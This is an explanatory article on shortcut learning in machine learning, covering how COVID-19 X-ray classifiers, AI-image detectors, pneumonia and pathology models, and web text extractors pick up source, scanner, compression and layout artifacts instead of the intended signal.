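In a second experiment, again with the lungs covered, Maguolo and Nanni trained the network to separate COVID-19 images from the rest, but kept one of the older datasets out of training and used it for the test. The AUC was 0.68 and 0.62 for the two datasets made up largely of adults. It was 0.36, worse than guessing, for the children's X-rays, which resembled neither of the other two. The network labelled nearly everything COVID-19. Their explanation is that it had learned what the two negative training datasets looked like and treated anything else as positive.

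### Why better images were not enough

In *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021), Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues trained networks to distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonia and tried to remove the obvious differences between sources. They avoided images copied from papers, excluded children's datasets, and used software to crop each X-ray to the lungs, which removed most of the markers.

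| Training sources | AUC, same sources | AUC, new sources |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 from Germany, pneumonia from the US | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Both from the Valencia region | 0.96 | 0.63 |

Using similar sources helped, but most of the apparent performance still disappeared on data from new sources. One possible reason is that a hospital may use a particular X-ray machine only on its COVID-19 ward, so a model can identify COVID-19 patients by the machine's signature. Differences between hospitals can mislead a model even when a disease dataset contains both positives and negatives from each hospital.

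Ben Ahmed and colleagues then continued training the German–US network on 80 COVID-19 images from Spain and 80 pneumonia images from another US collection. Accuracy rose from 51% to 98% on the Spanish source and from 12% to 94% on the new US source. They suggest that this training may have taught the network to ignore source-specific features. But each new source had only one label, so the network could have done equally well by learning to recognise two more sources, and heatmaps did not show which explanation was correct.

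Models with high scores had seldom been tested in a way that could expose the problem. Of 15 earlier studies that Ben Ahmed and colleagues list, 14 tested their models on sources also used for training. The other study used an unseen source and reported a specificity of 40%, meaning that its model wrongly flagged 60% of the negatives.

### How common the problem was

Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, reviewed models for diagnosing COVID-19 or predicting its course from X-rays and CT scans. They found 415 relevant papers from January to early October 2020 and examined in detail the 61 that documented their methods well enough. They judged that none of the models had potential clinical use.

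The control group in 16 of the 61 papers came from a pneumonia dataset of children aged one to five. Most COVID-19 patients in the studies were adults, so a network could separate the classes by rib cage size. The papers often didn't mention the children's age. One reason may be that the dataset also circulated on the competition website Kaggle, where many researchers mistook the uploader for its creator.

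Roberts and colleagues use the term "Frankenstein datasets" for datasets assembled from other datasets and released under a new name. One such dataset combined several others without its makers realising that one of them already contained another. A team that trains on one dataset and tests on another may therefore be testing on some of the images it trained on. This happened in one of the 13 papers that reported an external test. Another 47 papers tested only on data from the same source as the training data.

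COVIDx, a merged collection popular with computer scientists, illustrates the consequences. *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) tested three published models on it. It found that all three had AUCs above 0.93 on COVIDx, but their performance dropped steeply on X-rays from elsewhere. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* later looked for shortcuts in COVIDx with models built to detect one image property each. It found that sharpness and contrast differed between positives and negatives in COVIDx, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

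Lower scores may be closer to what X-rays can support. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) describes a model with an AUC between 0.79 and 0.82 on four clinical datasets, including those three. At a fixed threshold, it detected only about half of the positive cases. Radiologists do not routinely diagnose COVID-19 from an X-ray alone, so a near-perfect score should have raised suspicion.

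### Real photographs as JPEG, generated images as PNG

Detectors of AI-generated images learn from real photographs and generated pictures, which necessarily come from different sources. GenImage, a large benchmark for such detectors, takes its real photographs from ImageNet and its generated pictures from eight image generators. The generators received ImageNet's class names as prompts or labels, so both halves show the same kinds of objects, but the files differ in format and size. Most ImageNet photographs are stored as JPEG, which saves space by discarding fine detail and leaves faint traces in the image. The generated pictures are stored as PNG, which discards nothing. ImageNet photographs also come in many sizes, while each generator produces squares of a fixed size, from 128 to 1,024 pixels wide.

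*Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) found the same compression mismatch in all six detection datasets it compared. In one of them, the real images were also PNG files, but most had been converted from JPEG. This conversion preserves the traces of earlier compression, so matching file extensions can hide the mismatch without removing it.

The researchers trained ResNet50, a standard image network, on GenImage. When they compressed the generated test images, the network misclassified more and more of them as real photographs, even at the high quality setting of 95. The network may have learned to associate JPEG traces with real photographs, or compression may have made the images harder to recognise as generated by destroying subtle traces left by the generator.

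To separate the two, Grommelt and colleagues compressed real photographs instead. They used uncompressed portraits from the FFHQ dataset and a detector trained on images from the generator Midjourney. If compression affected the detector only by destroying generator traces, it should make no difference here, because real photographs have no such traces.

| JPEG quality | Real portraits judged real |
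|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 80.45% |
| 95 | 94.84% |
| 90 | 98.93% |
| 80 | 99.95% |
| 60 | 100% |

Accuracy rose from 80% to 95% with the mildest compression. The detector had therefore learned to treat compression as evidence that a picture is real. Compression could also have removed fine detail that the detector mistook for generator traces in the portraits, but a further experiment makes it less likely that this fully explains the increase. The researchers retrained the network on images that all had JPEG quality 96, compressing the generated ones to match. On test images compressed at quality 95, average accuracy was then 67.2%, compared with 53.9% for the original detectors.

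Other detectors show a similar pattern. In *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images*, Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues (2024) tested the detector DIRE on pictures from the generator Stable Diffusion 2. Its AUC was 0.993 against JPEG photographs from the dataset COCO, but 0.355 against uncompressed photographs from the dataset RAISE. The generated pictures in the two tests also differed in size, so compression may not account for the entire gap. DIRE also averaged an AUC of only 0.534 on one of the datasets with JPEG photographs.

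### Testing for size

ResNet50 shrinks every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, which leaves traces that depend on the picture's original size. A typical ImageNet photograph is about 450 pixels wide and loses half its width, while a 256-pixel picture from the generator GLIDE hardly changes. Photographs that aren't square also lose more detail in one direction than in the other.

Grommelt and colleagues tested whether detectors used image size by measuring their accuracy on real photographs of different sizes. They used detectors trained on images of uniform JPEG quality, because the original detectors recognised almost every real photograph by its compression. The detector trained on BigGAN's 128-pixel pictures recognised most real photographs but did worse on very small ones. The one trained on Midjourney's 1,024-pixel pictures did worse on large photographs. Both tended to misclassify real photographs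 that were about the same size as the generated pictures in their training data. The detector trained on Stable Diffusion showed no trend with size, because Stable Diffusion's 512-pixel pictures are about as large as most of the real photographs.

The researchers then matched both properties by keeping only real photographs with JPEG quality 96 and sides of about 450 to 550 pixels, and pairing them with 512-pixel generated pictures compressed to the same quality. They also balanced the number of real and generated pictures in each ImageNet class. This reduced the training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000, but average accuracy across generators still rose from 71.68% to 82.74% for ResNet50, and from 74.09% to 85.83% for Swin-T, a network with a different design. Part of the gain could come from a change in the test, since the researchers compressed the PNG test images for the new detectors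 to avoid testing them on an unfamiliar format.

Accuracy did not rise everywhere. Detectors trained on Stable Diffusion lost about 7 points on pictures from Wukong, another generator with 512-pixel output. Their earlier success on Wukong had partly depended on the shared picture size, so it overstated their ability to recognise a new generator.

Matching the compression alone slightly improved accuracy on other generators, which is more surprising because all parts of GenImage share that artifact. Grommelt and colleagues offer two explanations. Without the shortcut, the networks may have had to learn traces that the generators actually leave. Alternatively, generators trained on JPEG files may imitate JPEG traces, so the original detectors may have learned to tell real JPEG traces from imitations. That distinction may not carry over well to other generators.

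### When compression appears to help

Format differences can also distort the evaluation of a detector that was never trained on the dataset. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) examines detectors that compute a score with an existing model instead of learning from labelled examples. One of them uses part of Stable Diffusion to encode and decode a picture, then measures how much the picture has changed. Generated pictures should change less than real ones.

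On 1,500 images from GenImage, one version of this detector improved as the researchers compressed the images more heavily. Its AUC rose from 0.740 without added compression to 0.757 at JPEG quality 70 and 0.762 at quality 50. Zhou and Wang attribute much of the rise to the images' original file formats. The real photographs had already been through JPEG compression, so further compression initially changed them less than the generated pictures. Someone unaware of this difference could conclude from the scores that destroying detail makes generated pictures easier to detect.

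They repeated the test after saving all the images as JPEG files at quality 95. The rise shrank from 0.022 to 0.011, and almost all of the remaining rise came from BigGAN, whose small images, once enlarged, react unusually to compression. Another version of the detector that used a different network to measure the change in an image lost accuracy with compression both before and after the correction.

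The correction changed little else. Scores without heavy compression moved by at most 0.01, and the detectors still did well and badly on the same generators, so their failures came from the detectors themselves rather than the file formats. A second method, which measures how sensitive a picture is to added noise, ranked real and generated pictures the wrong way round for Stable Diffusion 1.5 both before the correction (AUC 0.408) and after it (0.400).

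This effect is much smaller than the one Grommelt and colleagues found, probably because their networks had learned from labelled examples in which format predicted the label. A training-free score can react to compression, but it was never trained to rely on it. Saving everything at quality 95 also only partly corrects the problem, because the real photographs have then been JPEG-compressed twice and the generated ones once. Grommelt and colleagues point out that the second compression leaves traces too.

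### Checks before merging

Most of these problems would have been visible in a table of basic file and patient information, broken down by label:

| Property | COVID-19 X-rays | GenImage |
|---|---|---|
| Source | New repositories for positives, older collections for negatives | ImageNet for real images, eight generators for the rest |
| File format | Often compressed copies from papers for positives | JPEG for real images, PNG for generated ones |
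| Size | Proportions that may reveal the dataset | Varied for real images, fixed for each generator |
| Date | From 2020 for positives, often earlier for negatives | Photographs older than the generators |
| Patient age | Mostly adults for positives, sometimes young children for negatives | Not applicable |

The most important entry is the number of examples with each label in each source. If every source has only one label, reweighting can't balance them, because the positive source has no negatives to weight more heavily. Methods that train a network to ignore the source also fail, because the network would have to ignore the label too. The team then needs different data. *COVID-19 Classification of X-ray Images Using Deep Neural Networks* (2020), for example, used X-rays from four Israeli hospitals, with positives and negatives taken from the same machines.

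If some sources contain both labels, the team can compare positives and negatives within each source. It can also restrict the dataset to values that both classes share, as Grommelt and colleagues did with image size and compression. For X-rays, this would mean excluding the children or finding children with COVID-19. Restricting the dataset removes more examples when the classes overlap less, and it removed more than three quarters of GenImage's training images.

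The table should record each file's properties before anyone converts or resizes it. Otherwise, a JPEG photograph saved as a PNG file will appear to match a generated picture. If a source is itself a collection, the team should also list the datasets it contains and search for duplicate images across all of them.

Metadata files don't record some differences between sources, such as the style of a laterality marker. DeGrave and colleagues made these differences visible by averaging all the X-rays in each repository into one image. The lungs blurred together, but markers that were always in the same place and differences in border brightness remained visible.

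## Gathering medical images from hospitals and scanners

A dataset can contain label-correlated artifacts even when all the images come from one hospital and every diagnosis is correct, because staff take images differently depending on how ill the patient is. *Optimising Chest X-Rays for Image Analysis by Identifying and Removing Confounding Factors* (Aslani, Lilaonitkul and colleagues, 2022) describes how this happens with chest X-rays. The beam normally passes through the patient from back to front, but from front to back if the patient is too ill to stand. The heart then looks larger, the lungs may be less full, and the image is marked with a word such as "sitting" or "supine". A network can use any of these differences to infer that the patient is probably in poor health, without detecting disease in the lungs.

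Doctors' suspicions also influence which images exist. British hospitals rarely take side views in emergency care, and when they do, it is often only to check something suspicious in the front view, so in their data a side view is itself a sign of disease. Images can also show signs of treatment, such as the tube that drains air from around a collapsed lung. Hospitals that receive the most serious cases have higher rates of disease, so anything that identifies the hospital helps predict the diagnosis.

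Some of these clues contain real medical information, unlike a photographer's tag on a picture of a horse. For example, a doctor's decision to order a bedside X-ray may reflect how sick the patient is. Whether a model should use such a clue depends on what the model is for and where it will be used.

### Pneumonia at three hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. The largest group came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection, which later supplied negative examples for COVID-19 datasets.

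| | X-rays | Patients | Mean age | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH Clinical Center | 112,120 | 30,805 | 46.9 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai Hospital | 42,396 | 12,904 | 63.2 | 34.2% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 3,683 | 49.6 | 1.0% |

Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays were portable scans, which staff take at the bedside of patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The Indiana X-rays all came from outpatients. Mount Sinai also used a looser labelling standard than the other two hospitals, counting an X-ray as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Its 34.2% positive rate therefore reflects both sicker patients and looser labelling.

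After training networks to detect pneumonia, Zech and colleagues trained another to identify the hospital an image came from. It was right for 99.95% of NIH test images, 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai and 95.6% of those from Indiana. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would not have hidden the source, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

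Knowing the hospital was already enough for a good score. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the pneumonia cases in the combined NIH and Mount Sinai data, but only 20% of the other X-rays. Suppose a program ignores the images, ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, and orders patients within each hospital at random. If p is Mount Sinai's share of the pneumonia cases and q its share of the rest, then

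AUC = ½ + (p − q)/2 = ½ + (0.91 − 0.20)/2 ≈ 0.86.

On the actual test set, Zech and colleagues measured 0.861.

One pneumonia network was trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH. Its AUC was 0.931 on the combined test set, but 0.805 on the Mount Sinai part alone and 0.733 on the NIH part alone. The combined score is higher because it includes comparisons between patients at different hospitals, which doctors don't need help with and which a network can usually get right by recognising the hospital. On X-rays from Indiana, whose scanners and patients were not in its training data, the AUC was 0.815.

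This drop doesn't mean that combining the hospitals made the network worse, since networks trained on NIH or Mount Sinai data alone scored only 0.725 and 0.756 in Indiana. The internal score of 0.931 was misleading. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the combined network runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

### Changing only the disease rates

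The hospitals differ in many ways besides their pneumonia rates, so Zech and colleagues ran an experiment to isolate the effect of the difference in rates. They assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of the patients overall. The groups differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. In the table, the AUC for the hospital alone is calculated with the formula above.

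| Pneumonia rate, NIH / Mount Sinai | Hospital alone | Network, same two hospitals | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The hospitals were presumably just as recognisable in every group, so the experiment changed how useful the artifact was for predicting the label, but not how easy it was to detect. The balanced network scored lowest on the hospitals it trained on and highest in Indiana. The confidence intervals for the Indiana scores overlap, so the ranking of the five networks there is uncertain. The gap between internal and external scores is clearer, since it was statistically significant for all four unbalanced groups and absent for the balanced one.

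### Scanners within one hospital

A hospital that develops a model only for its own patients can have the same problem. Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell whether a portable scan came from Mount Sinai's wards or its emergency department, and it classified all 6,254 test images correctly. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colours, with air appearing white, and distinctive text. The researchers discovered this only when they looked through the images by hand.

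Scanner differences may be invisible to people. The breast MRI dataset *SpurBreast* comes from one university hospital with scanners of two magnetic field strengths, 1.5 and 3 tesla. In one version of its training data, every image with a tumour came from a 1.5-tesla scanner and every image without one came from a 3-tesla scanner. Other versions linked the label to a different property. The researchers trained two networks on each version and tested them on patients for whom the link did not exist.

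| Property tied to the label | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (400 training patients) | 75–76% | 77–81% |
| Type of surgery | 70–75% | 74–77% |
| Menopausal status | 71–85% | 69–71% |
| Ethnicity | 81–85% | 71–72% |
| Field strength | 99% | 52–55% |
| Image upside down | 100% | 52% |

Each property predicted the label perfectly in training, but the networks relied on some much more than others. The type of surgery a patient will have is probably hard to infer from an MRI image, and tying it to the label did little harm. Field strength affects the entire image, and the networks learned almost nothing else, even though the example images from the two kinds of scanner look alike to a person.

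### Chest drains

Pneumothorax is a collapsed lung caused by air in the chest, and doctors often treat it by inserting a drain. Hospital archives contain many X-rays taken after the drain was inserted. A network trained on these images can learn to identify pneumothorax by the drain, which is often easier to see than the collapse.

In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) trained networks on up to 24,000 X-rays, half with pneumothorax, from CheXpert, a large public dataset. They tested the networks on sets of 300 X-rays with pneumothorax and 300 without, varying how many of the positive cases had a drain. They also tested them on NIH data.

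| Positive cases with a drain | AUC, CheXpert | AUC, NIH |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.847 | 0.811 |
| Half | 0.810 | 0.744 |
| None | 0.767 | 0.655 |

An earlier study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a similar gap on NIH data. The network they tested had an AUC of 0.94 for cases with drains and 0.77 for those without, but the overall AUC of 0.87 didn't show this difference. When Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues increased the training set from 4,000 to 24,000 X-rays, the gap shrank only slightly, from 0.10 to 0.08 on CheXpert and from 0.17 to 0.16 on the NIH data.

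The test sets contained different patients, so differences in their lungs could explain part of the gap. They also included no patients with a drain but no pneumothorax, so the tests could not measure how often a drain alone triggers a false alarm. Editing the drain out of an X-ray would be a cleaner test, like removing the copyright tag from a horse picture. Still, the pattern appeared in two datasets in which different people labelled the drains.

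Patients who have already been treated need the diagnosis least. Zech and colleagues warn that a network trained on images of these patients could miss a pneumothorax in the emergency department because the patient doesn't have a drain yet.

### Pen marks, rulers and coloured patches

Doctors may draw on the skin around a suspicious mole before removing it, or hold a ruler beside it to record its size. If they do this more often for moles that turn out to be cancer, a classifier can learn to treat ink or a ruler as evidence of cancer. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in which Winkler and colleagues added skin markings to close-up pictures of moles. They found that this could reverse a network's diagnosis, even though the mole itself was unchanged.

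Some pictures from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), a major public source of skin images, contain coloured calibration patches, and these patches occur with benign lesions. A classifier that has learned this link may overlook a cancer next to a patch.

In *S²COPE*, Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026) tested this with a vision-language model that wrote several descriptions of each photograph in a collection of plants and animals. They used CLIP to score how well each description distinguished its photograph from others, then trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring descriptions. When they applied the model to 29,967 ISIC images, it produced phrases such as "green circular patch" and "orange circular marker", although they had given it no information about the patches. They used existing patch labels to choose which groups of phrases to filter by, and removed the matching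 images from the training data. Of the removed images, 95.5% had a patch, and the filter removed 83.4% of all patched images.

To measure the effect, researchers inserted patches into pictures of malignant lesions that the classifier had diagnosed correctly. The patch caused an error in 74.9% of these pictures before filtering and in 59.9% after filtering and retraining. Because the test used only pictures that the classifier got right without a patch, these rates don't measure how many cancers it misses in ordinary use.

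Some of the remaining errors may have occurred because the filter left about one in six patched images in the training data. The classifier also still represented each image by its similarity to the same list of descriptions, including descriptions of patches, so it could easily detect them. The experiment doesn't separate these causes, but it shows that deleting most of the images with a known artifact can leave much of the problem in place.

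### Tissue slides and The Cancer Genome Atlas

Pathologists diagnose cancer by examining thin slices of tissue under magnification. A laboratory preserves and stains the tissue, and a scanner then turns the slide into a digital image. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) points out that tissue processing, stains and scanners introduce variation unrelated to biology.

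The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), one of the largest public collections, contains slides from more than 140 institutions. Each slide has a code for the site that supplied the tissue. According to *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), each code stands for one institution and one type of cancer, so the code alone reveals the cancer type. A random split puts slides with the same code in both training and test data, so any visible signature of the site can raise a model's test score.

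However, a model receives the slide, not the code. An institution that supplied several cancers has a separate code for each, but its staining and scanning may look much the same across all of them. The visible signature therefore predicts the cancer type less reliably than the code does, though it can still predict it well if an institution mostly contributed one type.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, used this overlap to compare the two kinds of information. They selected 2,000 small image patches covering five cancer types and five institutions, most of which had supplied at least three of the types. They then tested ten pathology foundation models, which learn from large collections of mostly unlabelled slides and convert each patch into a list of numbers, its features. Developers build diagnostic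 tools on these features. From the features of one model, Phikon-v2, a simple classifier identified the institution with 99.3% accuracy but the cancer type with only 83.0%.

The institution also influenced classification errors. De Jong and colleagues classified patches by their nearest neighbours, the patches with the most similar features, and examined the neighbours responsible for wrong answers. For Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest of these neighbours came from the same institution as the misclassified patch, compared with 20% expected by chance.

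### PathoROB's robustness index

PathoROB, a benchmark whose journal article appeared in June 2026, applies the same idea to 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. Its robustness index starts from a patch and finds the k patches with the most similar features, where k is between 11 and 61 depending on the dataset. It then counts two kinds of neighbour over all the patches:

- SO is the number with the same biological class but from another centre.
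- OS is the number with another class but from the same centre.

The index is

RI = SO / (SO + OS).

Neighbours that match on both class and centre, or on neither, don't count, because they don't show which of the two made the patches similar. Suppose a patch has 60 neighbours. Of these, 25 match on both, 5 match on neither, 18 share only the class and 12 share only the centre. The index is then 18/30, or 0.6. A score of 1 means that every neighbour that counts shares the class, and a score of 0 means that every one shares the centre. (De Jong and colleagues had used a different index, the number of neighbours with the same class divided by the number from the same centre, which can exceed 1. The two scales are not comparable.)

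None of the 20 models in the benchmark scored 1. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a test of prostate cancer models that cited the results before the journal article appeared, gives their range as 0.463 to 0.877. Models with more training data tended to score higher (correlation 0.69). Standardising the stain colours and statistically correcting the features reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that helped create PathoROB, the hospital could be identified from the models' features with 88–98% accuracy. In one case, a model confidently classified a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital the model had associated with healthy tissue.

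Phikon-v2's average score of 0.47 hides a very poor result on one dataset. It scores 0.019 on Camelyon, a set of lymph node slides from five Dutch centres, because almost all the neighbours counted in the score come from the same centre but have a different diagnosis. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, plotted the model's features for these slides. The three centres that used the same scanner formed one cluster, while the other two, each with its own scanner, formed separate clusters. This suggests that, in this dataset, the scanner affects the features more than anything else about the hospital.

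The index does not identify which laboratory step is responsible, since centres differ in staining, scanning and surgery at once. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* (Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues, 2026) instead simulates specific, measurable changes in the stain. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft tissue tumours, found that foundation models performed fairly well despite variation in staining and scanners, particularly when the training data included a few slides with different stains.

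### Teaching models to ignore the scanner

Developers can also adjust a foundation model after its original training. *Contrastive fine-tuning* introduces SPECTRA, which does this using images of nearly identical tissue that differ in staining and scanning. The images come from PLISM, a public dataset that covers 46 human tissue types and 91 combinations of 13 stains and seven scanners.

At each training step, SPECTRA takes 900 locations in the tissue under two combinations, say stain A with scanner 1 and stain B with scanner 2. For each patch from the first, the model has to find the same location among the 900 patches from the second. In its basic form, the loss to minimise is

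L = −log [exp(s₊/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)],

where sⱼ is the similarity between the patch and candidate j, s₊ is the similarity to the correct match, and τ is a constant, here 0.07. The loss is low when the correct match is much more similar than the other 899 candidates. All the candidates have the same stain and scanner, so recognising these is no help in finding the match. Training changes less than 5% of the number of parameters in the original model, through small added components.

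Filiot and colleagues, who work mostly at the company Waiv, also fine-tuned foundation models for robustness but did not publish the details of their method. Five models appear in both studies:

| Model | RI before | RI after SPECTRA | RI after fine-tuning by Filiot and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
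| H-optimus-0 | 0.80–0.81 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

The average across all ten models that Filiot and colleagues tested rose from 0.72 to 0.87. SPECTRA raised the index for all seven of its models, by 0.05 to 0.37, but its developers also used the index to decide which version of each model to keep, so these gains are somewhat optimistic. SPECTRA also raised the average AUC on 38 slide classification tasks by 0.01 to 0.04, depending on the model, which is better evidence that the features remained useful. Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) used a related approach in *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features* and also found fewer signs of dataset-specific information in the features.

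SPECTRA lowered scores on one classification task built from TCGA slides in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points. If the original models had been using site signatures to recognise cancer types, losing that ability would be an improvement. But the fine-tuning could also have removed useful biological information, for instance because the differently stained images came from neighbouring tissue slices, which don't contain exactly the same cells. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* acknowledges that its experiments can't distinguish the two explanations. Testing on slides of the same cancers from institutions outside TCGA would help distinguish them, since a model that had only lost a shortcut should not do worse on those slides.

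### When a model may use the acquisition

Reading an image correctly requires some information about how it was acquired. A front-to-back X-ray exaggerates the size of the heart, so a model that looks for an enlarged heart should take the view into account. This works in any hospital because the geometry of the beam causes the distortion.

Local disease rates are also legitimate evidence. By Bayes' rule,

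odds of disease given the image = odds of disease in the hospital × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more common such an image is among people with the disease than among people without it. Taken at face value, the pneumonia rates in the study by Zech and colleagues make the odds at Mount Sinai about 43 times those at NIH for identical lungs. A doctor ought to consider a real difference of this kind. But a network that has learned it from the style of a corner marker has no valid rate for a third hospital, and it will go wrong at Mount Sinai if the hospital replaces its scanners or starts taking different patients. It is safer to give the model the local rate as a separate number that staff can check and update.

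Zech and colleagues point out that a network could rate portable scans as more likely to show pneumonia, and that a model relying on common medical practice might even work well in other hospitals. This could be reasonable if the purpose is to predict which patients will deteriorate, because the choice of scanner reflects a doctor's judgement of the patient's condition. It is little help to a doctor who wants to know what is in the lungs, because they already know that the patient was too ill to leave the ward. They may also mistake the network's higher score for independent confirmation. Scanner type is also unreliable as a predictor in a hospital that routinely uses portable scanners for patients who are less ill.

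Chest drains and pen marks usually appear after a doctor has diagnosed or at least suspected the disease, while a diagnostic model should help before that. Testing at another hospital may not reveal that a model relies on them, because doctors there insert drains and mark moles too. In the experiments by Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, the networks trained on CheXpert also did much better on NIH patients with drains than on those without. A more informative test would use X-rays taken before treatment and pictures of moles not yet marked.

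## Turning web pages into text

Text from the web carries traces of the extractor, the program that converts a web page into the plain text that a language model trains on. Which parts of the page the extractor keeps and where it puts line breaks both depend on the page's layout.

### From HTML to plain text

Many large text corpora start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes copies of public web pages. Each page arrives as HTML, a code that mixes the words with instructions for displaying them. Common Crawl stores this code in WARC files and also offers WET files, which contain text it has already extracted. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond a Single Extractor* that older corpora such as C4 came from the WET files. Most newer teams run their own extractor on the HTML to remove more of the boilerplate (menus, adverts and footers) around the main content.

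Web pages contain a lot of boilerplate, such as menus and footers. In *Babbar26 main × genre*, Bournonville, Levy and colleagues (2026) marked the main content of 1,111 pages from 1,006 websites by hand. The median length was 29,037 characters for the full page and 5,824 for the main content, although some of the difference may be link addresses and other code. Boilerplate is also worse to train on. In *ReScraper*, Yu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to extract and clean pages, then switched off its extraction step so that the boilerplate stayed in. The corpus nearly doubled, but the benchmark score of a model trained on it fell from 0.273 to 0.228, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

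Three extractors are especially common, and they work differently:

- jusText, which Nvidia's Nemotron-CC corpus uses, divides a page into blocks and judges each by its length, its share of links and how many common words like "the" it contains. It favours full sentences and usually discards tables.
- Trafilatura, the choice for FineWeb, also tries to keep lists, tables and comments, and can fall back on jusText.
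- Resiliparse, the choice for DCLM, applies simple, fast rules to the HTML tags.

Extractors' mistakes depend on the type of page. In *WCXB*, Foley (2026) compared the output of extractors with a reference version of the main content for 1,497 pages. The F1 score in the table is high when an extractor finds most of the right words and adds few wrong ones.

| Type of page | Resiliparse | Trafilatura |
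|---|---|---|
| Article | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Documentation | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Company service page | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Forum | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Product | 0.61 | 0.56 |

Forum text is difficult to extract because many extractors treat anything labelled as a comment as boilerplate, even though comments are a forum's main content. Resiliparse keeps more of the main text than Trafilatura, but also more boilerplate. It included 22.8% of the boilerplate phrases that Foley checked for, compared with 6.6% for Trafilatura.

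### One page, two extractions

The two versions below illustrate how a permissive and a strict extractor might convert the same page from a fictional clinic. Both are simplified and are not the output of particular tools. Each ↵ is a line break.

| Part of the page | Permissive extractor | Strict extractor |
|---|---|---|
| Menu | (removed) | (removed) |
| Heading | Iron deficiency ↵↵ | Iron deficiency ↵ |
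| Paragraph | Low iron can make you tired. ↵↵ A blood test can confirm it. ↵↵ Foods rich in iron include: ↵↵ | Low iron can make you tired. A blood test can confirm it. Foods rich in iron include: |
| List | • lentils ↵ • spinach ↵ • red meat ↵↵ | (removed) |
| Footer | Reviewed by our medical team. © Northfield Clinic | (removed) |

Both versions contain artifacts that the clinic's writers did not intend. The permissive version keeps the list and the footer but adds double line breaks between sentences. Resiliparse often adds these breaks, which makes DCLM text easy to recognise. The strict version has cleaner paragraphs but ends with a colon that introduces nothing.

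The choice of extractor also affects which pages reach the corpus, because later filters act on the extracted text. Li and colleagues ran the same pages through Resiliparse, Trafilatura and jusText, then applied DCLM's filters to each result. Of the pages that passed the filters with at least one extractor, 61% passed with only one. The differences partly depended on the website, so changing the extractor can change how much of a particular website ends up in the training set. Among sites with at least 50 pages that passed, 27% had at least 60% of those pages from a single extractor.

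### How layout comes to predict content

Pages on the same website usually share a template, with the same menus, headings and footers but different text. In *AICC*, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2025) used this regularity to process Common Crawl with less computation. They grouped its 300 billion HTML pages into about 1.2 billion clusters of similar structure, averaging 250 pages each. A language model selected which parts of one representative page to keep, and simple rules applied the same selection to the rest of the cluster. A mistake on the representative page can therefore recur throughout the cluster, so extraction errors can be correlated with the template.

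Websites also specialise. A clinic writes about illness, while a shop describes its goods. Anything that identifies the template therefore says something about the topic, just as a scanner's signature can reveal a hospital and its rate of disease. Suppose that 2% of the pages in a corpus are medical, and that a certain pattern of headings and short lists appears on half of the medical pages but on only 5% of the others. By Bayes' rule,

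P(medical | pattern) = (0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 17%.

The pattern is a weak clue, but it makes a medical topic more than eight times as likely. A language model can use this to predict "dose" rather than "discount" as the next word. Several weak clues together may nearly identify the website.

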